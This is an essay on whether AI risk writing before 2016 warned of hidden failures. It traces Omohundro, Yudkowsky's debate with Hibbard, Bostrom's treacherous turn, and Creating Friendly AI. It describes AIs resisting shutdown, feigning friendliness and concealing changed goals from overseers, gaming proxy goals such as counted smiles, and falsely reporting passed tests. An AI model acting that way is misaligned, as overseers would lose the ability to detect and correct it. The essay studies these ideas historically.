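# Did early writing on AI risk warn of hidden failures? The treacherous turn and its predecessors, up to 2015

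## The question and the ideas it rests on

Research on AI risk studies how advanced AI could cause harm on a very large scale and how people could prevent it. A small group of writers developed most of its basic ideas between the 1960s and 2015, before the machines they described existed. Researchers now put much of their effort into failures that look fine to an AI's *overseers*, the people who build, test and judge a system and can correct it. A *hidden failure* is a flaw in an AI's goals or behavior that the overseers do not detect while they can still correct it.

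Critics say the early literature predicted blatant misbehavior, and that people in the field shifted their emphasis to hidden failures when it did not appear. Defenders reply that the literature warned of hidden failures from the start. Texts from before 2016 can settle the historical part of this disagreement.

### What good behavior is evidence of

The more likely a dangerous AI is to pass safety tests, the less a pass should reassure overseers. For example, an overseer might think a system's goals are equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and expect a safe system to behave well in testing 95% of the time. If she thinks a dangerous one would behave well only 20% of the time, good behavior multiplies the odds of safety by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, and her probability of danger falls from 50% to about 17%. If she thinks a dangerous one would also behave well 95% of the time, the ratio is 1 and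 her probability of danger stays at 50%.

Good behavior in tests counts against the early writers if they expected a dangerous AI to misbehave in plain view, but not if they already held that it would look safe. In the first case, anyone who later raises the 20% to 95% has amended the theory. The later emphasis on subtle failure is a *continuation* if it repeats an early argument and a *revision* if it replaces or amends one.

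A revised theory may still be correct, and people ought to change their theories when the evidence goes against them. But the new version needs its own argument and cannot rely on the old one's credibility. Someone who always thought good behavior uninformative does not have to revise that view when systems behave well, but should still explain what observation would distinguish a dangerous system from a safe one.

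### The writers

The starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and Good called the resulting runaway improvement an "intelligence explosion." The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Good was hopeful on the whole. He opened by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he spent most of the paper on memory and meaning in the brain.

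Three decades later, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up Good's idea of a runaway in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and was much gloomier about it. He predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and he complained that Good had not pursued the "most disturbing consequences" of his idea.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the problem into a research program at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky (2007) released a draft of his chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published the next year. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) summarized the institute's case in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the danger lies in indifference,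 because people need scarce resources to live and an AI may have other uses for those resources. Their remedy was "Friendly AI," whose benevolent motivations stay stable while it improves itself.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the argument that most of the others relied on. In *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) claimed that AI systems with harmless goals will not be harmless unless their designers take great care.

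Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, restated Omohundro's idea more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). *Superintelligence* (2014), his book and the best known in the field, introduced the term *treacherous turn* for the case where an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on its overseers once it is strong.

### Why a chess robot would resist the off switch

This literature uses "goal" in a fairly minimal sense. For Omohundro, an intelligent system has a goal if it takes the actions most likely to bring about some outcome. His argument does not depend on whether its builders used neural networks or theorem provers, or on whether it feels anything.

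A *final goal* is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is a step toward a final goal. Bostrom gives the example, in a footnote, of filling out a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to do it, but people with very different ambitions do it because the trouble from not filing would interfere with nearly any ambition. His *instrumental convergence thesis* generalizes this: some instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He paired it with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might have no final goal except calculating the digits of pi.

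Omohundro had reached the convergence claim through the example of a chess robot, which he chose because it seems so harmless. He presented the argument in a ten-minute talk in March 2008 and posted the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

Suppose the robot's only goal is to play good chess. A more efficient algorithm would help it in every later game, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. But self-modification is also dangerous by the robot's own standard, because a mistake that altered the goal would spoil all its later play. Omohundro therefore expected such a system to study itself closely before changing anything, and to state explicitly the goals that its programmers had left implicit in the code.

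The explicit form he had in mind is a *utility function*, which gives each possible outcome *o* a number U(*o*). The system picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability the system assigns to an outcome if it takes the action, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The reason for expecting this form comes from economics. A system whose choices do not fit the pattern can lose resources without gaining anything it values. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel.

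The troubling tendencies all follow from that one sum. Suppose U counts games of good chess. A future in which the robot is off contains no games, and one in which somebody has rewritten its goal contains few, so actions that keep the robot running and protect its goal score higher. (Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrate goal protection with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he judges the pill by his current values.) Energy, matter, space and time help with chess and almost anything else, so the robot has reason to acquire them, and U contains no term for whoever had them before. Barriers do not change the sum much, because if a modification serves the goal, the system treats a lock on its own code as another problem to solve.

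Omohundro allowed for exceptions to the tendencies he described. A system whose goal is to switch itself off has no reason to survive, and a system in a conflict might gain by adding retaliation to its goals and letting its opponents see that it had. He called the tendencies "drives" only in the sense that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted." Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist.

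In the talk, the robot resists openly. It tries to stop its owner from pulling the plug, breaks into other machines, copies itself and steals, all of which people would notice. But the premises do not require open resistance. A robot that thinks it would lose a fight over the plug can expect to play more chess if it behaves well for now, and by 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues had drawn that conclusion from Omohundro's premises. Bostrom cautioned that convergent reasons let an observer predict what an agent will value, but not the particular actions it will take, since a superintelligence may find means that nobody else would think of. Overseers may therefore know that a system has reason to gain resources without knowing what to watch for.

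### How far the argument reaches

Omohundro met a lot of resistance. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalled red-faced audience members screaming that economics does not describe intelligence. He also recalled others who said his argument applied only to evolved systems, or only to systems built on logic.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes a better objection. It argues that a chess program's goals have meaning only inside the search space its programmers defined, so more computing power will never lead it to a move outside the game. This seems right about ordinary chess programs, which search over board positions and have no representation of their own plug. But Omohundro was talking about systems that model how their actions affect the world, and the objection is much weaker for those. It does mean that his warning can't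 be read as a prediction about every program with a goal.

*Artificial Intelligence*, a recent philosophical review by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes a different worry, raised by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He argues that even if survival and resources help with most conceivable goals, future systems will have particular goals, shaped by training and human intentions, and those may not be typical. The review also discusses Eric Drexler, who doubts that advanced AI needs goals of this kind at all. These are serious points about whether the early writers were right, but they matter less to the historical question, which depends on what those writers believed and what they inferred from it.

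Two further ideas determine how long overseers have to find a flaw. One is Good's self-improving machine. Yudkowsky and colleagues saw that each improvement speeds progress by making the system better at finding the next, but that progress also slows as the easy improvements run out. They thought the first effect might well outweigh the second, and that an AI with humanlike research ability could reach superintelligence before researchers and policymakers could develop adequate safety measures.

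The other idea is a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough power that nobody can stop the AI. A participant in Katja Grace's reading group *Superintelligence 7* (2014) gave Bostrom's definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Once an AI has that, detecting the flaw no longer helps. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that an AI would gain such a position easily. He argued that even a thousandfold gain in productivity would leave a billion-dollar project smaller than the world's militaries. A sudden jump in ability might change this, but he thought such a jump was not too likely. If he is right, overseers have more time and more chances to correct mistakes, and a flaw has to stay hidden for longer to cause the most harm.

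### Outcomes and flaws

People arguing about early AI risk writing regularly fail to distinguish a failure from its hidden cause. When a bridge collapses because of a crack inside a girder that no inspector saw, the cause was hidden, but everybody sees the collapse.

A *conspicuous failure* is an outcome that any observer would at once recognize as wrong. The early texts describe many, including human extinction. Yudkowsky and colleagues, for example, described AIs that harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for their own ends. But the flaw behind a conspicuous outcome may or may not show while overseers can still correct it, so readers cannot infer from an ending such as a world full of paperclips what the overseers saw in testing.

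A flawed goal can also cause a failure that is easy to see. Omohundro described a chess robot whose goal is to maximize an internal count of games won. It could stop playing and increase the count directly. The robot would be useless, and its owner would notice the flaw almost immediately.

Once the questions are separated, critics and defenders could each be right about something. An author may predict both an obvious catastrophe and a long period before it in which nothing looks wrong. Whether early writing warned of hidden failures depends on the passages about that period, which give three different reasons why a flaw might not show.

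A failure may stay hidden because the situation has not yet changed. The AI pursues a *proxy goal*, one that matches the intended goal only in some situations, and testing happens to cover only those. Bales and colleagues describe a system trained to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which made sense around monsters, but it kept doing so in places that had none. In a *context-change failure* like this, the AI deceives nobody and pursues the same goal throughout.

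Or the AI may conceal the flaw. In *deceptive compliance*, it behaves as its overseers wish because misbehaving would get it corrected or shut down. The overseers correctly observe that it is behaving well, but they draw the wrong conclusion from this.

In *evaluator manipulation*, the AI gains approval by deceiving, altering or replacing whoever or whatever judges it, which makes the verdict worthless.

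Testing in more varied situations is a sensible precaution against a context-change failure. It helps much less against an AI that can tell when it is being tested, and it doesn't help if the AI has manipulated the people or software that interpret the results.

### Four tests for continuation

Later writers on AI risk often cite the early ones. Bales and colleagues cite a 2023 paper and Bostrom's book side by side for the possibility that a system appears safe during development and becomes dangerous in deployment. They treat the two sources as describing the same idea. An early warning describes that idea only if it meets four conditions.

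The warning must date from before 2016. This is mostly easy to check, though publication dates can mislead. Bostrom's book came out in 2014, but *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, already used the phrase "treacherous turn" and listed the book as forthcoming. Muehlhauser applied the phrase to a 1977 novel. Such matches need checking against the older text's own words, because a reader who already knows the concept will see it in many places.

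The warning must also describe the same mechanism. Vinge wrote that superhuman intelligence would probably surprise even the researchers who created it, who would protest that all their previous models had been catatonic and they were only adjusting some parameters. This is a good warning about a surprising leap in ability. But he does not say that the earlier models had bad goals that testing missed, so the passage is weak support for the claim that he foresaw hidden failure.

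The warning must also apply to the same kind of system at the same stage. A claim that a superintelligence would fool its overseers implies little about a system of roughly human ability, and less about a program that cannot represent its overseers. Likewise, an argument about an AI that already runs the power grid does not establish what an AI would do in a laboratory before its release.

Finally, the warning must be essential to the text's argument, so that the author's conclusion or advice would not hold without it. Good's remark about docility raises the problem of control in half a sentence, but the rest of his paper does not depend on it.

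Defenders have most reason to worry about this last condition. A passing remark with the right date, mechanism and kind of system proves that somebody had thought of hidden failure, but it does not answer the critics, whose complaint is about what the case for AI risk rested on.

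## Failures that pass testing because the AI's situation later changes

Yudkowsky developed his main example of a context-change failure in a long argument with Bill Hibbard, a visualization specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard had proposed a way to make very intelligent machines care about people. Yudkowsky thought such a machine would behave well while its programmers could still correct it and turn deadly afterwards. They argued on public mailing lists in 2003 and again in 2006, so their messages record what each claimed and when.

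### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, expected people to build intelligent machines within about a hundred years, and machines far more intelligent than themselves shortly after. He thought rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics would not control them, because laws are always ambiguous, and he worried that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes as a lawyer does. He wanted instead to give the machines good values and let them learn how to behave.

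Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines as their innate emotions. The complex machines would use *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries different actions and learns to favor those that earn reward. People's happiness would count as reward and their unhappiness as punishment. The complex machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness so they could plan for it.

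Hibbard warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because the deaths of unhappy people would raise the average. He also thought it very dangerous to give machines any interests of their own. But he did not ask whether the part of a machine that recognizes happiness would still work once the machine could do things that no machine had done in training.

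### Yudkowsky's reply

On May 10, 2003, Yudkowsky (2003) told Hibbard that the scary case was somebody getting the definitions wrong, so that the AI did not do what its makers thought it would, rather than a conflict of interest. On May 29 he applied this to Hibbard's machine. He wrote that its values could be satisfied by "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins," and that it would appear to work as long as it lacked the physical ability to replace people with mannequins or calculated that it would lose the fight. Hibbard (2003) quoted the passage in his answer the next day. The first condition describes a context-change failure and the second describes deceptive compliance, so Yudkowsky had both ideas eleven years before Bostrom's book.

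Yudkowsky (2008) gave the full argument in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which he was circulating as a draft in June 2006. He distinguished two ways of failing to build a friendly AI. In a philosophical failure, the programmers aim at the wrong thing, for example by building an AI to impose communism because they feel sure it will make people happy. In a technical failure, the code runs as written but does not do what the programmers think it does. His example was Hibbard's proposal.

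The argument starts from a stage in which the programmers are smarter than the AI and can change its code without its consent. They intend the AI to outgrow this stage. Once it is superhuman, they can no longer change it against its will, so they must rely on whatever goals they have already given it.

During development, the AI may be able to produce smiles only by solving the problems people set for it, as its makers wanted, so every smile they see it produce is real. Later the AI is superhumanly intelligent and has its own nanotechnology, which builds things on a molecular scale. It can now make objects that its recognizer puts in the same category as smiling people, and far more of them than there are people, so it covers the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. In Yudkowsky's words, the AI "appears to work fine during development", and the catastrophe comes only once it is more intelligent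 than the people who built it. Bostrom's later example of an AI built to make its sponsor happy has the same structure.

Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that a superintelligent AI would know this was not what people meant. He answered that the AI is not given its code to check and send back if it is wrong, because the code *is* the AI. It may understand what its makers meant without having any goal that makes this matter to it. He thought programmers might be able to write code that does care, but that this would be a hard technical problem, and that a botched attempt might reward the AI for rewriting the programmers' brains so that they approve.

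This warning meets the test of importance better than a passing remark would, because Yudkowsky's argument depends on the flaw staying hidden. He assumes that programmers can edit the AI freely during development. If it made a tiny smiling face in the laboratory, they would presumably notice and fix the flaw, preventing this kind of catastrophe. In a footnote, he calls this form of failure "especially dangerous because it will appear to work within a fixed context." A critic could fairly point out that the smiling faces take up a small part of a long chapter, which gives other reasons to worry about AI.

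### A worked example

Suppose *U* is the AI's proxy goal, the number of smiles its recognizer counts, and *V* is the true value of an action to people. A *V* of zero means people are as well off as if nobody had run the AI.

| Option | When the AI can choose it | Proxy score *U* | True value *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell jokes | In development | 4 | 4 |
| Solve tasks | In development | 10 | 10 |
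| Make tiny smiling faces everywhere | Once superhuman | 1,000,000 | −100 |

An AI that maximizes *V* and one that maximizes *U* will both solve tasks during development. Once the third option becomes available, the AI maximizing *V* will keep solving tasks, but the AI maximizing *U* will make tiny faces instead.

During development, a safe AI and one that fails only after its situation changes will both solve their tasks every time. An overseer who tests an AI at that stage therefore has no reason to think it is safe, however many tests it passes.

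Repetition does help against other kinds of flaw. If a dangerous AI misbehaved at random in 1% of tests, it would pass a thousand tests in a row with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, so a clean record would be strong evidence that an AI didn't have this kind of flaw. But the AI that maximizes *U* has no such error rate, because solving tasks really is its best option in every test.

Adding more options, such as paying compliments, doesn't help either if they score 6 on both measures. The overseer needs an option on which *U* and *V* disagree. Suppose the AI gets robot hands and discovers that it can tickle people, which scores 12 on *U*, the proxy, but only 1 on *V*, the true measure. An AI that maximizes *U* will start tickling and one that maximizes *V* won't, so the overseer can tell them apart with a single test.

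Much therefore depends on whether the AI gets a revealing option like this while people can still correct it. If its abilities grow slowly, it will probably get at least one, and perhaps many. If they leap, it may go from telling jokes and doing tasks to remaking the galaxy with little in between. Yudkowsky thought a leap was quite possible, and compared a self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor. If each improvement triggers 0.9994 more on average, a single one leads to about 1,700 in total before the process dies out. If each triggers 1.0006, the process can keep growing. A tiny change in the AI could therefore have a huge effect. The comparison shows how a leap could happen, but not that AI development has such a threshold. People who expect gradual progress have good reason to find the smiling faces example less worrying.

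### The tank story

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a story about the US Army, which wanted a neural network (a program that learns from examples) to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 200 photos, 100 of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each set. It classified all 100 remaining photos correctly. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

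Holding back half of the photos was good practice because it would have exposed a network that had merely memorized the other half, but it could not catch this flaw, since the network could get the right answer from the weather in both halves.

The story is probably not true. Yudkowsky wrote in a footnote that it might be apocryphal and that he could not find a first-hand report. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern collected many versions and found that they differ on almost everything, including the decade, the army and whether the tanks were photographed in sun or under clouds. A 1998 version already has the 200 photos from Yudkowsky's version, half of them locked in a vault, and its author also thought the story might be apocryphal. Jeff Kaufman did his own search in *Detecting Tanks* and found a 1992 article that calls the story a "legend."

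Gwern's best guess is that the tank story began as a suggestion that people later retold as a real event. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin emailed Yudkowsky that the story came from him. About fifty years earlier, he said, he had heard a talk on training a network to detect tanks, and had stood up to say that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone had checked. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did publish work in 1964 on recognizing tanks in aerial photos, with numbers of images similar to those in the story. They reported no failure, and their method seems to have removed differences in overall brightness.

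So the tank story explains the idea well enough but isn't evidence of how often such failures occur. The real cases Gwern cites are mostly milder. One image classifier turned out to be recognizing horses by a copyright watermark. In another study, a program trained to recognize cars in one collection of photos fell from 57% accuracy to 36% on a different collection, a big drop that still left it far from useless.

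The story also fits Yudkowsky's worry less well than it seems to, because the Pentagon found the flaw by testing the network on new photos before relying on it. That kind of test is easy, since anybody can photograph a tank in different weather. Programmers cannot test a weak AI in the same way, because they cannot give it the options a superhuman AI would have.

The smiling-face failure is worse than the tank failure in another respect. The tank network only classifies the photos people show it, so a rare mistake does limited harm. Hibbard's machine tries to bring about whatever its recognizer scores highest. If the recognizer is right about nearly everything but scores one kind of object far too high, a powerful enough machine has a strong incentive to find that kind of object and make a lot of it.

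### Hibbard's objections

Hibbard had already objected in 2003 that Yudkowsky's machine was too stupid to count as intelligent. He wrote that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions, and that it would come to connect human happiness with family, food, freedom and meaningful work. He himself enjoyed the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, he wrote, but he had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

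When Yudkowsky circulated the draft chapter, Hibbard (2006) sent him three complaints on June 5. Hibbard wrote that he had never proposed to use neural networks like the Army's. He also argued that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do, and that tiny smiley faces would not fool it. Finally, he objected that Yudkowsky was criticizing an idea Hibbard had replaced in 2004.

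The 2004 version has two layers of learning. The first learns to recognize people and their happiness, and gets its reward when the people it currently recognizes agree with it. The second learns how to act, and gets its reward from human happiness as the first layer currently defines it. The definition of happiness can therefore keep improving, whereas the 2001 design froze it. Two days later, Hibbard explicitly repudiated the hard-wiring.

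In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), which Yudkowsky's chapter links to, Hibbard argued that reinforcement learning is a general framework and that Yudkowsky had confused it with one particular algorithm. He also accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky (2006) answered both points. He wrote on June 6 that the tanks illustrated a general problem with learning from examples, and that Hibbard had not described any algorithm that avoids it. He also argued that continued feedback would not help. A young AI cannot make tiny smiling faces, so nobody ever corrects it for counting them as smiles. Once it can make them, a few frowning programmers count for very little against a vast number of tiny smiles.

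On June 12, Yudkowsky answered the charge of contradiction. He agreed that a superintelligence can tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Even the tank network could tell any two photos apart, he argued, because their pixels differ. What matters, in his view, is whether the superintelligence classifies the smiley, the face or both as examples of its goal.

He imagined training data in which three human smiles are positive examples and twelve other things (dogs, cats, boats and a car) are negative ones. Later the AI encounters more human smiles, along with smileys, galaxies and nanofactories. One rule classifies only the human smiles as positive, and another includes the smileys too. Both rules fit all the training data, and the new data doesn't show which one the programmers meant. He said a neural network the size of a planet would have the same difficulty if it had only the same examples.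 In the two-layer version, the AI could make tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" and count those as people agreeing with it.

This resolves the contradiction, because an AI can know what people mean by a smile and still pursue something else. It shows only that the AI could learn the wrong rule from the training data, not that it will. Hibbard made his best point in his June 15 reply. He wrote that people agree almost unanimously about what counts as a human, and that a sufficiently intelligent system rewarded for agreeing with them will learn to classify things as they do.

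He may be right that it would learn to. Learning systems favor some of the rules that fit their data over others, and the rule people use might come fairly naturally to them. But if a recording of agreement earns as much reward as real agreement, learning the human category gives the AI no reason to stick to it. Neither man had experiments to cite. The later system that kept collecting shields where there were no monsters shows that an AI sometimes learns the wrong rule, at least in a simple game.

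Hibbard eventually gave up the proposal for a different reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that the AI would get the most reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy, a flaw in his 2001, 2004 and 2008 versions. He still thought the smiling-faces argument was wrong, but now called it moot. Yet testing would miss the flaw he conceded for the reason Yudkowsky gave, since a weak AI can't modify people and would have to please them as they are.

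### "Context disaster"

Yudkowsky later named this problem "context disaster" on a page he wrote for Arbital, a website that explained technical ideas. The term covers cases where a weaker AI's good behavior fails to correlate with good outcomes once the AI is smarter or people have deployed it. He compared testing to drawing balls from a barrel, which can support statistical guarantees about later draws from the same barrel but not about draws from a different one.

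This undated page is poor evidence of what people thought before 2016. It mentions *Superintelligence*, so it cannot be older than 2014, and one of its examples depends on the date January 1, 2017, which suggests that Yudkowsky was still working on it shortly before then. It also describes, without naming the author, a proposal published in a journal to teach an AI its goal with pictures of smiling faces. This is presumably Hibbard's proposal, though his also included voices and body language. The messages of 2003 and 2006 are much better evidence for dating the idea.

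The page does make the idea more exact. Call the plan that scores highest on *U* among the AI's early options π₁, and the plan that scores highest among its later, wider options π₂. Yudkowsky says that "more options, more problems" occurs when three things hold:

- Early on, the programmers expect π₁ to have a *V* above zero.
- Early on, the AI also expects π₁ to have a *V* above zero.
- Later, the AI expects π₂ to have a *V* below zero.

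In the worked example, π₁ is solving tasks, with a *V* of 10, and π₂ is making tiny faces, with a *V* of −100. Yudkowsky makes this a treacherous turn by changing only the second condition, so that the AI already expects its plan to end with a *V* below zero, while the programmers expect the same thing as before.

He also explained why the million in the example was not just bad luck. Any proxy overrates some options and underrates others. An AI that picks the highest-scoring option will tend to pick one that the proxy overrates, and with more options to choose from, it can find more extreme errors. He called this "Goodhart's Curse." It gives some reason to expect trouble from a proxy that looked accurate in development, though how much depends on the size of the errors.

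Overseers can try to fix each error as it appears. In a fable on the Arbital page, programmers train an AI to produce smiles, and it behaves well until it learns to get them by tickling people. The programmers change its goal to rule this out. The AI grows smarter, reads Wikipedia and realizes that heroin would produce far more of what it counts as happiness. But it remembers the tickling and predicts that the programmers would change its goal again. So for now it doesn't give anyone heroin, and it behaves in the way it thinks the programmers will find most reassuring.

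## The AI that pretends to be safe: statements before 2014

The AI in that fable practices deceptive compliance, but the fable may date from after 2015, and Yudkowsky gave the idea only half a sentence in his 2003 message to Hibbard. Several other texts from before 2014 describe an AI that bides its time. They differ a good deal in what the AI hides and in how seriously their authors took the possibility.

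### A program that plays dead

Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) is about a program that breaks into computers and uses them to spread. According to Muehlhauser's summary in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the program then finds ways to improve its own intelligence and starts to seek survival and resources. It also learns to fake its own death so that it can gain power in secret and later turn on people. Muehlhauser applied Bostrom's phrase "treacherous turn" to this novel.

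The label fits the timing, since P-1 waits until it is strong, but P-1 hides its existence. People who think a program is gone have no behavior to judge, so they stop looking. In deceptive compliance, the overseers are still watching and are reassured by what they see. The novel therefore has little to do with whether passing a test is evidence of safety. A novelist also only has to make the plot work, not argue that real machines would do the same. The book does show that the idea of a program growing in secret was in print by 1977.

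### An AI that feigns friendliness

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out a design for an AI that would be benevolent and stay benevolent while it rewrote its own code. The roughly 280-page document clearly describes deceptive compliance, but it also contains several passages that critics could fairly quote against the claim that early writers expected such deception.

The description comes in a section on what Yudkowsky called a "flight recorder." He imagined a mature AI, with humanlike general intelligence and social reasoning, that suffers an error and no longer wants to be friendly. Like a person in its place, it would probably realize that it and its programmers are now at odds. Until it becomes superintelligent, its best course is to "feign Friendliness and conceal any cognitive alteration" from the programmers, who could reverse the change.

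Yudkowsky also considered a more honest AI that offers its programmers a deal. It promises not to make trouble, and in return they store it on disk until it can receive the rights of a citizen. In a footnote, he explained that the AI's choice would depend on its chance of losing a fight or failing to fake cooperation, and on how it values a small, certain share of the solar system compared with a chance at all of it.

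Suppose a citizen's share is one six-billionth, roughly one person's portion in 2001, and the AI values the whole solar system exactly six billion times as much as that share. If *p* is its chance of getting everything by deceit, it does better by deceiving whenever

*p* > 1/6,000,000,000

Nearly any chance is good enough. Most people would take the deal, because each addition to their wealth is worth less to them than the one before. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with a simple numerical goal might not value gains this way. His case for deceit therefore depends partly on how the AI values additional gains, and an AI with more humanlike preferences might confess and negotiate.

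His remedy was the flight recorder, which records every input to the AI with exact timing. If the hardware is entirely deterministic, the programmers can use this record to reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment. Without it, an AI could decide to hide its goals, do so, and look perfectly normal from then on. The record gives people unlimited time to search for the moment of that decision, so the AI would have to disguise its thoughts well enough to defeat both existing tools and any that people might invent later.

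Checking the whole record would take as much computing as the AI had used since its creation, and people would have to build the analysis tools without the AI's help. Yudkowsky therefore suggested a "poor man's flight recorder," in which the AI writes its thoughts in readable form to storage it cannot alter. This works only if the desire to hide is visible in what the AI writes, people can recognize it, and the AI writes it down before being able to disguise it.

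The less demanding version needs the AI's cooperation, so Yudkowsky proposed teaching a young, friendly AI never to conceal its actions or thoughts from its programmers, and to help build safeguards against its own future self. He reasoned that if the future self concluded that hiding was justified, it was more likely to have gone wrong than to be right. He admitted that the programmers could instead make a bad mistake and give a friendly AI good reason to hide from them, but he judged this less probable and less disastrous.

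In a table of assumptions near the start, he also included that an AI "would probably succeed in hiding unFriendly cognition if it tried." He called this assumption "conservative" in the engineer's sense, as when an engineer designs a toll bridge for ten times the expected traffic, mostly heavy trucks, without predicting that the trucks will come. The table is good evidence that he thought designers should prepare for a deceptive AI, but weaker evidence that he expected one.

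### What the same document has against it

The flight recorder and the rule against concealment take up about eight pages of *Creating Friendly AI*. A much longer part argues that people worry about the wrong things. Yudkowsky complained of an "adversarial attitude," in which people picture AIs as slaves who may revolt or allies who may betray them. He called the idea of AI rebellion "outright silly," because it suggests a hidden, burning resentment. People evolved to resent low status in a tribe, but nobody has to build that resentment into a machine.

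This is consistent with the flight recorder section, though the two seem to conflict. Yudkowsky was rejecting resentment as a motive, and an AI whose goals have changed can feign friendliness without resenting anybody, because the pretense helps it reach its new goals. He spent little time on safeguards against a hostile AI because "if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." Someone who believes this would not rely on overseers to catch the problem later.

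Yudkowsky's passage about honest mistakes is harder for defenders to explain. He wrote that a nervous observer should expect a hundred innocent mistakes before one that made the AI unfriendly at all, and "several dozen blatantly obvious" catastrophic failures before one that nobody noticed. If she had never seen an honest mistake cause a catastrophic failure, she could be fairly confident that no such failure had happened, though a footnote adds that she still can't relax.

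If "several dozen" means 36, and such failures arrive at random, the first one has a 1 in 37 chance of being hidden, or about 2.7%. If the overseer in the opening example had used this figure instead of 20%, good behavior would have lowered her probability of danger to about 3%, not 17%. On this view, good behavior is very reassuring, which is the opposite of what defenders say the early literature taught.

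But Yudkowsky immediately went on to describe a "Nightmare Scenario," in which an innocent error wrecks a young AI's goals without anyone noticing. This happens when the AI is already smart enough to hide the problem but not yet smart enough to find and fix such errors in its own code. He saw the danger but treated it as an unlucky exception, since he thought failures would usually be obvious.

He applied the same rule to AIs that people might breed by artificial evolution. He wrote that most mutations that destroy friendliness would probably do so blatantly. He proposed two screens for harmful mutations, the first using a tenth of the available computing power and the second using all of it. If no harmful mutation got past the first screen, then probably none had got past the second. If any got past the first screen, the breeders should abandon the whole method as unsafe.

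By 2006 Yudkowsky was stressing the example of the smiling faces, in which no blatant failure has to come before the catastrophe. The two positions are compatible, because the 2001 passage is about accidental errors and the later example is about a badly chosen goal. But his emphasis had changed, long before any advanced systems existed whose good behavior needed explaining.

The section on a sudden rise in intelligence has little to do with deceit. Yudkowsky wanted a counter that would detect when an AI was improving itself unusually fast. If the AI normally made 1,000 improvements a day, it should stop and call its programmers once 50,000 had accumulated without their approval. At 51,000 it should shut itself down, and at 51,050 separate code would shut it down if it had not done so. He worried that the AI might innocently mistake the counter for a bug and delete it. He also hoped that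 a more inventive AI would notice improvements the counter had missed and report them. An AI feigning friendliness would have good reason not to report them, but he did not discuss this.

No question in the document's FAQ is about whether an AI might pretend to be friendly. The closest is whether AIs will serve their own goals instead of humanity's, which Yudkowsky answered by asking where such goals would come from. The question he heard most often was whether an AI's subgoals might overthrow its main goal. He compiled the FAQ from questions people had often raised on mailing lists over the years, so the omission suggests that feigned friendliness was not a common worry there.

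Another answer in the FAQ says programmers could gain confidence in an AI by testing how it makes moral decisions with half its brain shut down, with false information and with bugs added to its code. An AI that easily passed tests that would have broken Gandhi would be "pretty darned Friendly." Yudkowsky planned for the AI to run these tests on a simulated version of itself, with safeguards in case the simulated version tried to break out. The results would be useful only if the AI running the tests were honest, and an AI feigning friendliness would have an obvious reason to report a pass.

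*Creating Friendly AI* has the right date, describes the right mechanism, and concerns an AI that its programmers can still correct. But its warning is only partly essential. The rule against concealment would make little sense without a fear of deceit, but most of the design would stand even if nobody had thought of deceit.

### The mailing lists

The idea circulated slightly before the official release in June 2001. On April 18, Yudkowsky (2001) announced a draft in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, a post to the Extropians list, where people interested in radical future technology had been arguing since 1991. The draft's table of contents already included the flight recorder, a safeguard called "Preserve transparency" and the discussion of the adversarial attitude. The post gives only the headings, so it does not show how the draft worded the argument.

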